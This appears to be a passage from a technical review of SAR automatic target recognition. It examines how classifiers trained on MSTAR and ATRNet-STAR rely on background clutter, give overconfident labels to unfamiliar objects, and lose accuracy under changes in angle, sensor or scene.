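Before re-weighting, clutter's share ranged from 27% in AM-CNN to 50% in ConvNeXtTiny, where the target's share was only 27%. Clutter outweighed the target in the four largest networks, and shadow had the smallest share in all eight. ConvNeXtTiny had the best test accuracy and AM-CNN the third best, so accuracy did not show how much a network depended on clutter. An engineer who chose among these networks by test accuracy would pick the one most dependent on clutter.

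Clutter's share rose early in A-ConvNet's training and then fell, as one would expect if differences in the ground are easier to learn than differences between vehicles. Even after training, the target region had a negative value for four of the ten classes, meaning that replacing the vehicle with noise tended to raise the score for the correct label.

### The contrast between vehicle and ground

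Li and colleagues traced part of this to the signal-to-clutter ratio (SCR), which compares the mean pixel value of the target with that of the clutter:

SCR = 20 log₁₀(target mean / clutter mean)

In the training chips, the average SCR is 9.3 decibels (dB) for the BTR-70 personnel carrier, so the vehicle is about 2.9 times as bright as the ground around it. For the ZSU-234 anti-aircraft gun, it is 16.7 dB, or about 6.9 times. In the test chips, the averages are 9.4 and 17.3 dB. The other eight classes fall between these two, and their order by SCR is the same in both sets except for one tie. A network that learns this contrast in training can therefore use it in the test.

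The contrast depends partly on the vehicle, because a vehicle that reflects more strongly has a higher SCR on the same grass. The vehicle can also change how the clutter looks. The standard conversion of MSTAR chips to ordinary image files stretches each chip to a fixed range of brightness, so a very bright vehicle makes its surroundings darker in the file. Some of the influence that Li and colleagues attribute to clutter may therefore come from the vehicle. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Shaya's network still reached 73.3% when he blanked out the vehicle and set each chip's contrast from the remaining pixels only, so that the missing vehicle had no effect on their brightness.

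To test the role of SCR, Li and colleagues removed the differences between classes. For each chip, they drew a new value SCR′ at random between 11 and 14 dB and multiplied every clutter pixel by

α = 10^((SCR − SCR′)/20)

If the new value is 12 dB, α is about 0.73 for a typical BTR-70 chip, which darkens its ground by 27%, and about 1.73 for a typical ZSU-234 chip, which brightens its ground by 73%. The vehicle and the clutter's texture (the relative pattern of lighter and darker specks) stay the same.

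After the re-weighting removed the difference in contrast but kept the texture, A-ConvNet's clutter share fell from 36% to 7%, so contrast explains most of its dependence on the ground. ResNet50's share barely changed, and ConvNeXtTiny's was still 45%. Li and colleagues concluded that the larger networks had memorised the texture. Although all the scenes are flat grassland, they note that the height, density and water content of vegetation affect its echoes, so two patches of grass can look different in radar images.

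The table can reasonably be read as showing that networks with more weights memorise more texture, but eight networks are a small sample, and they differ in much besides size. The larger ones, for example, started from weights trained on photographs. Such pretraining may reduce the problem, since it lowered ConvNeXtTiny's dependence on clutter and raised its test accuracy from 55% to 98%.

All eight networks lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy after re-weighting. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to a larger difference between the training and test clutter. A network that relies on a shortcut should lose accuracy when the shortcut changes. Some of the loss may have another cause, because SCR also depends on how strongly a vehicle reflects the radar beam, and the re-weighting hides that information too.

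### A study that found no role for clutter

Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP*. They used Grad-CAM heatmaps and two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, and report that a network trained on MSTAR classifies only from the target and that clutter plays no role.

The results could differ because the networks differed. A network can score highly on MSTAR using either the vehicle or the ground alone, so its design, starting weights and training can determine how much it uses each. Cropping tightly around the vehicle, as many MSTAR studies do, would also remove most of the clutter from the input. However, clutter's share was at least 27% before re-weighting in all eight networks that Li and colleagues tested.

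The choice of Grad-CAM alone doesn't explain the disagreement. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing applied the same method to a CNN with 97.6% accuracy and found that the network relied on clutter for six of the ten classes.

How people read heatmaps may matter more. In a chip of 128 by 128 pixels, an MSTAR vehicle fills a central area of roughly 40 by 40, so about nine times as many pixels lie outside that area as inside it. If the two areas contribute equally to a score, the average pixel on the vehicle contributes about nine times as much as the average pixel elsewhere. A heatmap of each pixel's contribution then shows a bright vehicle on a dark background, and a reader could easily conclude that the background does not matter. Li and colleagues avoid this by adding up the contributions within each region.

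A more direct test is to change the clutter and count how many labels change. When Geng and colleagues swapped the clutter in test chips, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. When Belloni and colleagues removed the clutter, a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Panati and colleagues may be right about their own network, but their conclusion conflicts with most of the evidence if it is applied to networks trained on MSTAR in general.

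### Training against the background

The most obvious remedy is segmentation, which removes everything outside the target before training. Heiligers and Huizing reached 97.2% on MSTAR with only the target visible, compared with 97.6% for their CNN on whole chips. With only the shadow visible they reached 77.0%, so removing the shadow along with the ground discards some legitimate evidence. Segmentation also needs an outline for every new chip. The SARbake outlines depend on knowing which vehicle is in the image, and Li and colleagues found that some still do not match it. In the field, software has to find the outline in the image, and a mistake can remove a gun barrel or leave a strip of grass. The outline also shows the vehicle's size, which may be useful evidence or an artefact of how the software drew the outline.

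Shaya avoided that last problem by using a square of the same size in every chip. He applied the method to ATRNet-STAR, the larger and newer collection, which contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. The shortcut remains there, even though the collection's makers had criticised MSTAR for the link between vehicle and background. On the standard split, a network that was never shown the vehicles correctly labelled 63.3% of the chips, against 2.5% for guessing. Networks given whole chips scored 90.8%, and those given squares around the vehicle scored 87.3%. The vehicle's position within the chip explains little, because a network given only the location of the blanked square scored 5.2%.

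The standard split may explain why the shortcut persisted. It randomly assigns 70% of the chips to training and 30% to testing. Images of one parked vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly the same, so many test chips probably have a close copy in the training set, with the same grass around the vehicle. Adding more scenes does not prevent this if the same ground appears in both sets.

Splitting the data by scene is a harder test of the remedy. On that split, Shaya's network scored 22.8% with whole chips and 30.8% with the squares. Removing some of the background therefore helped, but the network still mislabelled more than two-thirds of the vehicles, either because it relied on the remaining ground or because the vehicles themselves looked different. Plenty of ground remains, since each square is 80 pixels wide and the median box around a vehicle, at 45 by 45 pixels, fills only about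 a third of it.

Background swapping keeps clutter in the training images but makes it useless for predicting a vehicle's class. Geng and colleagues gave vehicles new clutter during training, so that the same ground could appear with different classes. Peng and colleagues trained a network to compute similar features for a vehicle when its clutter changes. Swapping addresses the cause of the shortcut, because learning which ground goes with which vehicle no longer lowers the training loss. The method still needs an outline of each vehicle during training, but not when the trained network is used. Poor pasting can leave a visible seam. Some of a vehicle's echoes also bounce off the ground beside it, so the pasted vehicle carries traces of its old surroundings.

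Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, tried to do without outlines. They first kept only the central 40, 64, 88 or 128 pixels of each MSTAR chip, and found that the accuracy of two common networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, fell as more ground became visible. In Shaya's test, by contrast, accuracy was slightly higher on whole chips than on the central square. Both findings can be true, because clutter peculiar to one chip can reduce accuracy even while clutter typical of a class raises it. Dong and colleagues trained their networks without augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), so the extra pixels gave the networks more accidental detail to memorise.

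Their method borrows a formula from causal inference:

P(Y | do(X_f)) = Σ P(Y | X_f, Fᵢ) P(Fᵢ)

Y is the label, X_f stands for the features of the vehicle, and the Fᵢ are *n* groups of features that the network has extracted. The term "do" means that one sets the vehicle's features deliberately instead of just observing them together with whatever background they came with. The sum averages the prediction over the groups, each with probability 1/*n*. To put this into practice, a second network computes a weight for every feature, which is meant to be large for the vehicle and small for the ground. Training then minimises

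total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss with the weighted features

The second term is the regulariser, and λ controls its strength. The best value they tried was 0.1.

The regulariser raised accuracy on the standard MSTAR test for all four networks tested, with VGG16 rising from 92.8% to 98.6% and A-ConvNet from 98.4% to 99.2%. It also raised VGG16's accuracy from 96.4% to 98.4% when the depression angle changed from 17 to 30 degrees. On five versions of the T-72 that were not in the training set, VGG16's accuracy rose from 90.9% to 94.0%, although one version gained only half a percentage point.

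These gains do not show that the networks stopped using the background. Both terms of the loss reward correct labels, and neither identifies which features come from the ground. Since the ground predicts the label in MSTAR, training could give its features large weights. The second network also adds millions of weights, which might account for some of the improvement. A better score on the standard test is weak evidence of less dependence on clutter, because Li and colleagues' networks all scored lower once their clutter share had fallen. Dong and colleagues' harder tests varied the viewing angle and the vehicle but did not deliberately vary the ground. Retesting the improved VGG16 on chips with swapped clutter would show much more clearly whether it still relies on the background.

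A more recent method, SlotSAR, also separates the vehicle from the clutter without outlines. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) reports that SlotSAR achieved the best results to date on both MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR. Those results raise the same question as Dong and colleagues' gains, because models can score higher on the standard splits of both collections by using the background.

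In Shaya's tests, pretraining on SAR images increased a network's reliance on the background, although it might be expected to reduce it. SARATR-X, pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images, and ConvNeXt-Small both scored 99.1% on whole MSTAR chips. From the frame of ground alone, SARATR-X scored 79.2% and ConvNeXt-Small 73.3%. On ATRNet-STAR without the vehicles, they scored 67.5% and 63.3%. Shaya suggests that SARATR-X learned the texture of terrain because its pretraining consisted of filling in hidden parts of images, but he did not test this, and fine-tuning the network differently might narrow the gap.

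In most of these experiments, the shortcut is unintended and has to be inferred. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) instead planted shortcuts in MSTAR, so that the correct explanation was known in advance. In one version, a single background pixel depended on the class of the vehicle, and it blended into the ground so well that a person looking at the chips would have had difficulty finding it. In another, the clutter had extra speckle that depended on the class, while the vehicles were unchanged.

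## Confident labels for unfamiliar objects

In the experiments on backgrounds, the correct answer was always one of the classes in the training data, but in the field it often isn't. Suppose the earlier stages pass a chip of a farm tractor to a network trained on the ten MSTAR vehicles. The network computes a score for each vehicle class, and the program reports the class with the highest score, so it labels the tractor as a tank, a truck or one of the other eight. Engineers call such a network a closed-set classifier because it assigns every input to one of its trained classes. The tractor is an out-of-distribution input, meaning a kind of input absent from the training data.

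Standard training does not prevent this error, because every training chip has a correct class and the loss depends only on the probability the network gives that class. Training therefore provides no guidance for objects outside the training classes, as Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) gives the same reason for the poor performance of existing ATR methods on unknown classes. An ordinary ten-class network also lacks the "clutter" label of the 1993 classifier.

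### What the percentage means

A wrong label would matter less if it came with a low probability. The probabilities come from softmax, which turns the score z of each class k into

p(k) = e^(z(k)) / Σ e^(z(j))

where the sum runs over all the classes j. For three classes with scores of 1, 4 and 0, the exponentials are 2.7, 54.6 and 1, so the second class gets 54.6 / 58.3, or 94%. If the scores double to 2, 8 and 0, it gets 99.7%. The image has not changed and there is no new evidence. Doubling the weights in the network's last layer would have the same effect, and training tends to push in this direction, since larger scores keep lowering the loss even after every training chip has the right label.

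Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores, not on their overall level, so scores of −9, −6 and −10 again give the second class 94%. A tractor that matches all three classes badly can therefore get the same percentage as a clear image of a tank. The 94% means the object is probably the second vehicle, assuming it is one of the three, and that assumption is false for a tractor.

### High confidence far from the training data

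*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that, for a large family of networks, the probabilities become more uneven as an input becomes less like anything in the training set. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay switched on, every score is a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant. The network thus divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula.

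If we multiply all the pixel values of an input x by a growing number α, αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. Each score then follows a straight line, and the class with the steepest line pulls ahead without limit. For example, if two classes have scores of 0.5α + 3 and 0.7α + 1, each has 50% at α = 10, but the second has 88% at α = 20 and 99.97% at α = 50.

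Hein and colleagues prove that for almost every input x and any small positive ε, multiplying x by some α gives one class a probability of at least 1 − ε. The proof requires that no two classes respond identically to the pixels within a region, which the researchers expect of practically any normally trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant only raises the α needed. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because confidence here is high. The fault lies in the architecture, since networks whose units respond to the distance from stored examples approach equal probabilities for all classes far from their data.

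The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Preprocessing often rescales each SAR chip to a fixed range, so even a very bright building can't exceed it. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the construction on networks trained on ordinary images. They scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. The networks still gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images, depending on the training set.

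Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had already produced meaningless images that networks labelled with near certainty. Their program started from random pixels, changed some at random and kept a change whenever it raised the network's highest probability for some class. With a network that reads handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds of this produced static that the network labelled as a digit with 99.99% confidence.

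A network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was about 22%, although 45 classes reached 99% or more. Patterns with symmetry and repetition fooled it much more easily, with a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 rounds. One image that the network labelled "baseball" had red stitching on a white background and no ball. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an image needs only the features that distinguish a class from the others, not the whole object.

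They also tried to fix this by adding the meaningless images to the training data as an extra class. The retrained digit networks recognised those images, but the program found new ones that fooled them, even after many rounds of retraining. Nobody searched for a tractor that would fool the network, so these results show that confident errors are possible, but not how often ordinary objects cause them.

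### Why calibration does not help

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The usual way to achieve this is temperature scaling, which divides every score by a number T before softmax. Engineers choose T using held-back chips with known labels. With T = 2, the scores 1, 4 and 0 give the top label 74% confidence instead of 94%.

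The held-back chips show only familiar vehicles, so tests on them cannot reveal how confidently a network will label unfamiliar objects. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network labels 1,000 such chips with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. In the field it also receives 500 images of tractors and civilian lorries, and labels them with 90% confidence too. All 500 of those labels are wrong, so only 900 of the 1,500 labels given with 90% confidence are correct, or 60%.

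A larger T would lower the confidence for tractors, but also for tanks. With two classes, changing T never changes which of two chips has the higher confidence, so it can't make unfamiliar objects easier to separate from familiar ones. With more classes, the order can change a little.

Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio, in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, calibrate radar classifiers on problems with and without unknown classes. They also produce prediction sets, which are lists of classes meant to include the true one, with an error rate the user chooses. When two tanks look alike, a list can show the uncertainty better than a single label. But if the permitted answers are all military classes, with no "unknown" option, the list will be wrong for every tractor, whatever error rate the user chose.

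### Four ways to reject an object

Most rejection methods compute one number for each input and compare it with a threshold. The simplest uses the highest softmax probability and withholds the label if that probability is below the threshold. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that this assumes unknown objects receive low probabilities. The assumption fails for an unknown object that resembles one trained class much more than the others.

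Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, study these objects in photographs of birds, aircraft and other subjects. Their method checks whether the input has enough evidence for the particular class the network predicted, instead of applying one confidence standard to all classes. It substantially reduced confident false acceptances while rejecting the same share of known objects. They did not test it on radar images, where the evidence for a class changes much more with the viewing angle.

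The energy score restores the overall level that softmax discards:

E = −log Σ e^(z(j))

A high energy indicates an unfamiliar input. Scores of 1, 4 and 0 give an energy of about −4.1, while −2, 1 and −3 give about −1.1, although softmax gives the top class 94% in both cases. Energy can therefore detect a tractor that matches every class badly, but not one whose bright points resemble a turret, because a high tank score lowers the energy. The level of the scores is also partly arbitrary, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the usual training loss unchanged.

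A third group of methods works on the features, the values in the layer just before the scores. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes one for identifying drones from their radio signals. For each known type k, it computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the training features. It then measures how far a new signal's features z lie from that mean, relative to the spread of the class in each direction:

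d(k) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

If a signal's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest known drone type is at least three standard deviations above that type's average distance, the program rejects the signal as an unknown drone. This three-sigma rule assumes that distances within a type follow a normal distribution. Real distances often have a longer upper tail, in which case the program rejects more drones of known types than intended.

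The deeper weakness is that training rewards only features that help to tell the known classes apart. If cab height doesn't help to distinguish the ten MSTAR vehicles, the network may discard it. A tractor that differs from a truck mainly in its cab will then have features close to a truck's, and no distance measured between those features can recover the lost difference.

The fourth approach changes the training itself by adding outliers, examples that belong to none of the classes:

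total loss = ordinary loss on labelled chips + λ × loss on outliers

The second term is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly, giving each of ten classes 10%. The number λ sets how much the outliers count. The network learns low confidence for the outliers in the training set, but the next unknown object may not resemble them. Hein and colleagues trained a network on ten kinds of photograph, and their outliers were noise images altered to be as misleading as possible. The network's average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value, but it stayed at 76.4% on photographs from a related collection with different classes.

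Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, apply outlier training to military vehicles. They train with three kinds of confuser (vehicles the system should reject) and keep others for the test, because a network tested only on the confusers it trained with could do well by memorising them. Training makes the feature vector long for the ten wanted targets and short for confusers. The system averages the vector's length over many separately trained networks and rejects an image chip if the average is too short.

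Flynn and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises the share of confusers rejected minus the share of targets rejected. This counts rejecting 1% of the targets as being as bad as accepting 1% of the confusers. Where civilian vehicles far outnumber tanks, an operator may want a different balance.

### Tests on radar images

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) has carried out much of the work on SAR. In 2021, Inkawhich and colleagues developed a form of outlier training that makes each outlier harder before the network trains on it. In some important settings, this nearly doubled the detection of unfamiliar inputs on SAMPLE, a collection that pairs real MSTAR images with simulated copies.

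*A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023) gives a more detailed comparison. Each run used seven of the ten MSTAR vehicles, chosen at random, as the known classes and held out the other three. The network first learned general features from about 100,000 unlabelled SAR chips, mostly of ships, and the same chips later served as outliers. The rejection score was the highest softmax probability at temperature T = 100.

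He reports the AUROC, the probability that a random familiar chip scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. A perfect method reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%. The table shows averages over 250 runs with 25 labelled chips per known class.

| Unfamiliar input | Ordinary training | Training with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Three held-out MSTAR vehicles | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 68.3% | 97.3% |
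| Simulated vehicles on grass | 52.5% | 87.2% |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |

With ordinary training, the classifier was usually more confident about a handwritten digit than about a military vehicle of a class it had trained on. Inkawhich calls this surprising and leaves it unexplained. Outlier training almost eliminated the problem, but it improved the result for held-out vehicles by only 2.3 points. It also slightly reduced accuracy on all ten classes, from 90.6% to 89.3%.

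Adding labelled chips helped more. With only one labelled chip per class, the AUROC for held-out vehicles was 56%, barely better than guessing, even with outlier training. The classifier evidently must learn the known vehicles well before it can separate them from others.

An AUROC does not determine how many familiar targets a system would wrongly reject, because that depends on the threshold. If the scores of familiar targets and unknown vehicles followed bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 84%, a threshold that keeps 95% of the targets would also accept about 59% of the unknown vehicles. A threshold that keeps 80% of the targets would accept about 29%. On a road with 1,000 unknown civilian vehicles and 20 tanks, the second threshold would produce about 290 false military labels and keep 16 of the tanks. Choosing a threshold is harder when familiar vehicles are seen from a steeper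 angle. Inkawhich found that their scores overlap with those of the held-out vehicles, so a threshold that reliably rejects unknown vehicles would also reject most of these familiar ones.

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), from Navy and Air Force laboratories, counted the targets that their method wrongly rejected. They trained networks on simulated SAMPLE images of ten vehicles, with heavy noise added, and tested them on 1,345 real images of the same vehicles. The method measures how far an image's features are from those of the nearest reference image. They set the distance threshold to reject 1% of the reference images, which were also simulated and noisy.

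The method rejected all 7,200 photographs of small objects and all 7,200 images of random noise. It also rejected 16% to 32% of the real images of known vehicles, depending on which of four networks supplied the features. As with the CFAR detector, the chosen error rate held only for data like those used to set the threshold.

Many of these rejections were unnecessary. The method rejected 432 images for the most accurate of the four networks, which had labelled about 336 of them correctly. Of the 913 images it accepted, about 76 had wrong labels. The method also rejected between 48% and 92% of the simulated images without added noise, although every network labelled at least 91% of them correctly. Rainey and colleagues conclude that the method is a poor guide to whether a classifier will work on new data, and their figures support this. However, their test included no unknown vehicles, so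 it can't show how many tractors the method would correctly reject for each tank it wrongly rejects.

Tests that begin with a chip also leave out the earlier stages. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), which deals with object detectors for ordinary images, points out that the AUROC does not account for unknown objects that the detector ignores. Ignoring an unfamiliar tractor does no harm if the user only wants correct labels, but a user who wants to know when a new type of armoured vehicle has arrived will miss a target if the detector ignores that vehicle.

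### Why an unknown vehicle is harder to reject than clutter

An unknown vehicle shares most of the properties that distinguish known vehicles from clutter, so the discrimination stage is likely to let it through. A bush often differs from all ten classes, so both its features and the overall level of its scores can indicate that it belongs to none of them.

Variation within each class makes unfamiliar objects harder to reject. A tank's radar image changes so much with viewpoint that its class boundary in feature space has to be wide, and it may then include other vehicles, such as tractors. Tightening the boundary excludes the tractors, but also some of the less common views of the tank.

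Results on ordinary images show the same effect of similarity. For a network trained on handwritten digits, Hein and colleagues set a threshold that kept 95% of the digits. It let through 37% of handwritten letters, 12% of pictures of clothing and 0.3% of greyscale photographs.

Inkawhich's table supports this only for the classifier trained with outliers, which found the held-out vehicles hardest to reject. With ordinary training, noise and digits were much harder to reject than those vehicles. So similarity is not the only cause of false acceptance, and an engineer can't assume that a classifier that rejects some unknown vehicles will also reject nonsense. Noise and digits are poor substitutes for trees or rocks, so the table does not measure how much easier natural clutter would be to reject.

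Well-trained classes can even attract images of vehicles that are on the list. When most types in ATRNet-STAR had training images at the test angle and a few did not, a network assigned most images of those few to the other types, according to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*

Clutter is also easier to collect. Engineers can gather thousands of image chips of trees, rocks and buildings and train the network to reject them, but they can't gather images of a vehicle that nobody has thought of. A partial remedy is to train on unlabelled data from where the system will operate, as *HOpenCls* (2025) does for hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each pixel. For a radar system, such data would include the local tractors and lorries. But it might also include some targets, which the network must not learn to reject, and it would contain no images of vehicles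 that had not yet arrived.

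## Errors when the sensor, scene or signal changes

A network trained on the ten MSTAR vehicles has no correct label for a tractor, and it may also mislabel a T-72 tank, which is one of the ten, if the new image differs from the training images. The radar may be at a steeper angle, the tank may stand among trees with its hatches open, or the image may come from another aircraft's radar, which uses a different wavelength. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

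### Different images or a different mix

Some shifts change what a class looks like, while others change only how often each class occurs. An engineer can correct for a change in class frequency without collecting new labelled images.

Suppose a network trains on equal numbers of tanks and trucks, labels 95% of the tanks correctly and mistakes 20% of the trucks for tanks. On an equal mix, its accuracy is 87.5%. At a site where only 4% of the vehicles are tanks, its accuracy falls to 80.6%, and only 17% of the vehicles it labels as tanks really are tanks, although no image looks any different. If the network's probabilities p(k) are calibrated on the training mix, this formula adapts them to the new one:

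p′(k) = p(k) r(k) / Σ p(j) r(j)

Here r(k) is the new frequency of class k divided by its training frequency. At this site, r is 0.08 for tanks and 1.92 for trucks, so a 90% probability of "tank" becomes 27%.

The engineer can estimate the new mix from unlabelled images. If the network labels 23% of the vehicles at the site as tanks, the true share q satisfies 0.95q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.23, which gives 4%. This calculation assumes that the network still labels 95% of tanks and 20% of trucks as tanks. If it misclassifies 23% of trucks as tanks because the view is steeper, the estimate would also be 4% at a site with no tanks.

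### Why a small turn changes a radar image

Most surfaces in a photograph scatter light in all directions, so their appearance changes gradually as the camera moves. Man-made objects reflect radar more like mirrors, and the strength of the echo depends heavily on the beam's direction, as Kreucher explains in *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*. At a wavelength of 3 cm, typical of the MSTAR radar, the echo from a flat plate one metre wide drops to zero when the plate turns about 0.9 degrees away from the beam.

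Interference has a similar effect. Two equally strong reflectors on a vehicle, one 30 cm above the other, can return echoes that fall in the same pixel. If the radar's viewing angle changes by Δθ, the difference between the two round-trip paths changes by about 2 × 0.3 m × Δθ. For a change of 1.4 degrees, this shift is 1.5 cm, or half a wavelength, so echoes that reinforced each other now cancel and a bright pixel goes dark. Bright points produced by three plates that meet in a corner remain, because the corner sends the beam back over a range of tens of degrees.

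Larger changes in depression angle also alter the outline. On flat ground, a vehicle 2.4 m tall casts a shadow about 9 m long at a depression angle of 15 degrees, but only 1.4 m long at 60 degrees. Its roof is nearer to the radar than the ground beneath it, so the roof appears too close to the radar in the image, an effect called layover. This displacement grows from 0.6 m at 15 degrees to 4.2 m at 60 degrees.

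Differences in a vehicle's configuration as small as the radar wavelength can affect its image. Engineers building the SAMPLE collection of paired real and simulated images had to check the position of equipment and small hatches at a scale of about three centimetres, according to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset for SAR*. An open hatch can add or remove a strongly reflecting corner.

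Terrain and weather change the surroundings and sometimes the target's own echoes. A building can put a vehicle in radar shadow, and layover can put a nearby tree's echoes on top of it. Rain changes how strongly soil and vegetation reflect. Switching to a sensor with a different wavelength can alter the interference in every pixel that contains more than one reflector, because the same difference in path length is a different fraction of the new wavelength.

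### Accuracy condition by condition

Researchers have long tested some of these changes on MSTAR, calling them extended operating conditions to distinguish them from the standard test, in which the depression angle changes by two degrees. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes more than 50 kinds of standard and extended test on MSTAR, covering changes in angle, vehicle version, noise, resolution, clutter and occlusion. Some of these tests are artificial. For example, researchers usually imitate an obstacle by setting part of the image to zero, whereas a real obstacle adds its own echoes. The public MSTAR collection also lacks images of some vehicles at steeper angles.

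Another weakness is that the test images' labels are public. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of methods tested on MSTAR, warns that this influences how researchers tune their methods, and proposes a fixed test with secret labels.

Recent networks do well on the extended test in which the depression angle changes by 13 degrees. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025) reports 94.1% for SARATR-X, the network pretrained on SAR images, compared with 99.6% on the standard test. One could conclude that viewing angle is nearly a solved problem.

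In ATRNet-STAR, Liu and colleagues trained ten networks under one set of conditions and tested them under another. For each test, the table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt (pretrained on photographs), SARATR-X and the best of the ten networks.

| Training → test | Training chips | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions, random split | 68,091 | 96.0% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
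| X band → Ku band | 27,711 | 88.4% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| One polarisation → three others | 24,361 | 83.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Depression 15° → 30° | 24,361 | 63.2% | 58.1% | 63.2% |
| Depression 15° → 45° | 24,361 | 45.1% | 41.2% | 45.1% |
| Depression 15° → 60° | 24,361 | 21.3% | 20.5% | 21.3% |
| Azimuth 0–60° → 60–360° | 18,636 | 21.1% | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Simple scenes → cluttered scenes | 19,584 | 16.5% | 19.5% | 33.6% |

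Smaller training sets do not explain the low figures, since the depression tests have as many training chips as the polarisation test, where accuracy stays above 80%. However, the results for band and polarisation are probably too optimistic. The radar recorded four polarisation channels, so a test image usually has a training counterpart that shows the same vehicle on the same ground from the same direction. A network could use the ground to identify the vehicle, so the tests are weak evidence of how it would perform with a new sensor flown over a new place.

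In the azimuth test, accuracy does not fall steadily with distance from the training views. SARATR-X scored 47% on views from 300 to 360 degrees but only 12% on views from 240 to 300 degrees. This is probably because vehicles are roughly symmetrical, so a view from 330 degrees is close to a mirror image of one from 30 degrees.

The scene test also changes the mix of classes. One of the two training scenes contains only 11 of the 40 vehicle types, so those types have about twice as many training chips as the others. The imbalance is much smaller in the test. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, the ConvNeXt network scored only 22.8% in new scenes but 96.8% on held-back chips from the training scenes, so the change in class mix cannot explain the low score. The vehicles and their surroundings must look different in the new scenes.

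Results here depend on training details as well as the choice of network. In woodland, Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt scored 4.2% and Shaya's ConvNeXt scored 20.0%. HDANet, the best network in the scene test, also learns to outline the vehicle during training and scored 27.6% in woodland. Networks that locate vehicles as well as naming them also do worse when the scene changes. The best average precision, which measures locating and labelling together, was 95.5% under matching conditions and 37.2% in the scene test.

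The aircraft that collected ATRNet-STAR flew mostly at night, in light wind and without rain, so the dataset can't be used to measure the effect of wet weather. The published total of 194,324 images includes each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. Shaya counts 97,375 separate chips.

### Gaps in the reference library

The depression tests in the table all use training data collected at 15 degrees. To test whether training on more angles would help, Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of the four angles, always with 230 chips per vehicle type. Adding an angle therefore meant fewer chips at each of the others.

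Accuracy depended mainly on how far the test angle was from the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% when the gap was 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Training at more angles did not help. When tested at 45 degrees, a network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0%, and one trained at both 30 and 60 degrees scored 71.3%. Training at 15 and 30 degrees reduced the score to 63.9%, because half of the chips came from 15 degrees, the less useful angle. The result might be different with many more chips at every angle.

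Networks trained at other angles did worst on the steepest view, where the best score was 41.6%. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the main reflectors change fastest at steep angles, but did not test this. The geometry supports the suggestion only for layover. For the vehicle 2.4 m tall, the roof's displacement grows by 1.8 m between 45 and 60 degrees but by only 0.7 m between 15 and 30. Its shadow changes more at shallow angles, shrinking by 4.8 m between 15 and 30 degrees and by 1.0 m between 45 and 60.

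A real reference library is more likely to lack a few vehicles at a given angle than to lack all of them. Shaya simulated this by training a network on chips of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of ten other types at 15 degrees only. At 60 degrees, the network labelled 9.0% of the ten types' chips correctly and gave 89.5% of them the label of one of the 30. When no type had training chips at 60 degrees, 22.4% of the ten types' chips were labelled correctly, so the extra data on the other vehicles had made the results for these ten worse.

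This experiment involves both kinds of shift. The ten types look different at 60 degrees, and the training data had no examples of them at that angle. The network can therefore lower its training loss by treating a steep view as evidence against those types. The correction for a new mix cannot fix this, because computing r(k) would require dividing by zero. The network labelled 69% of the other types correctly at 60 degrees, so someone looking only at its overall score could miss the failure.

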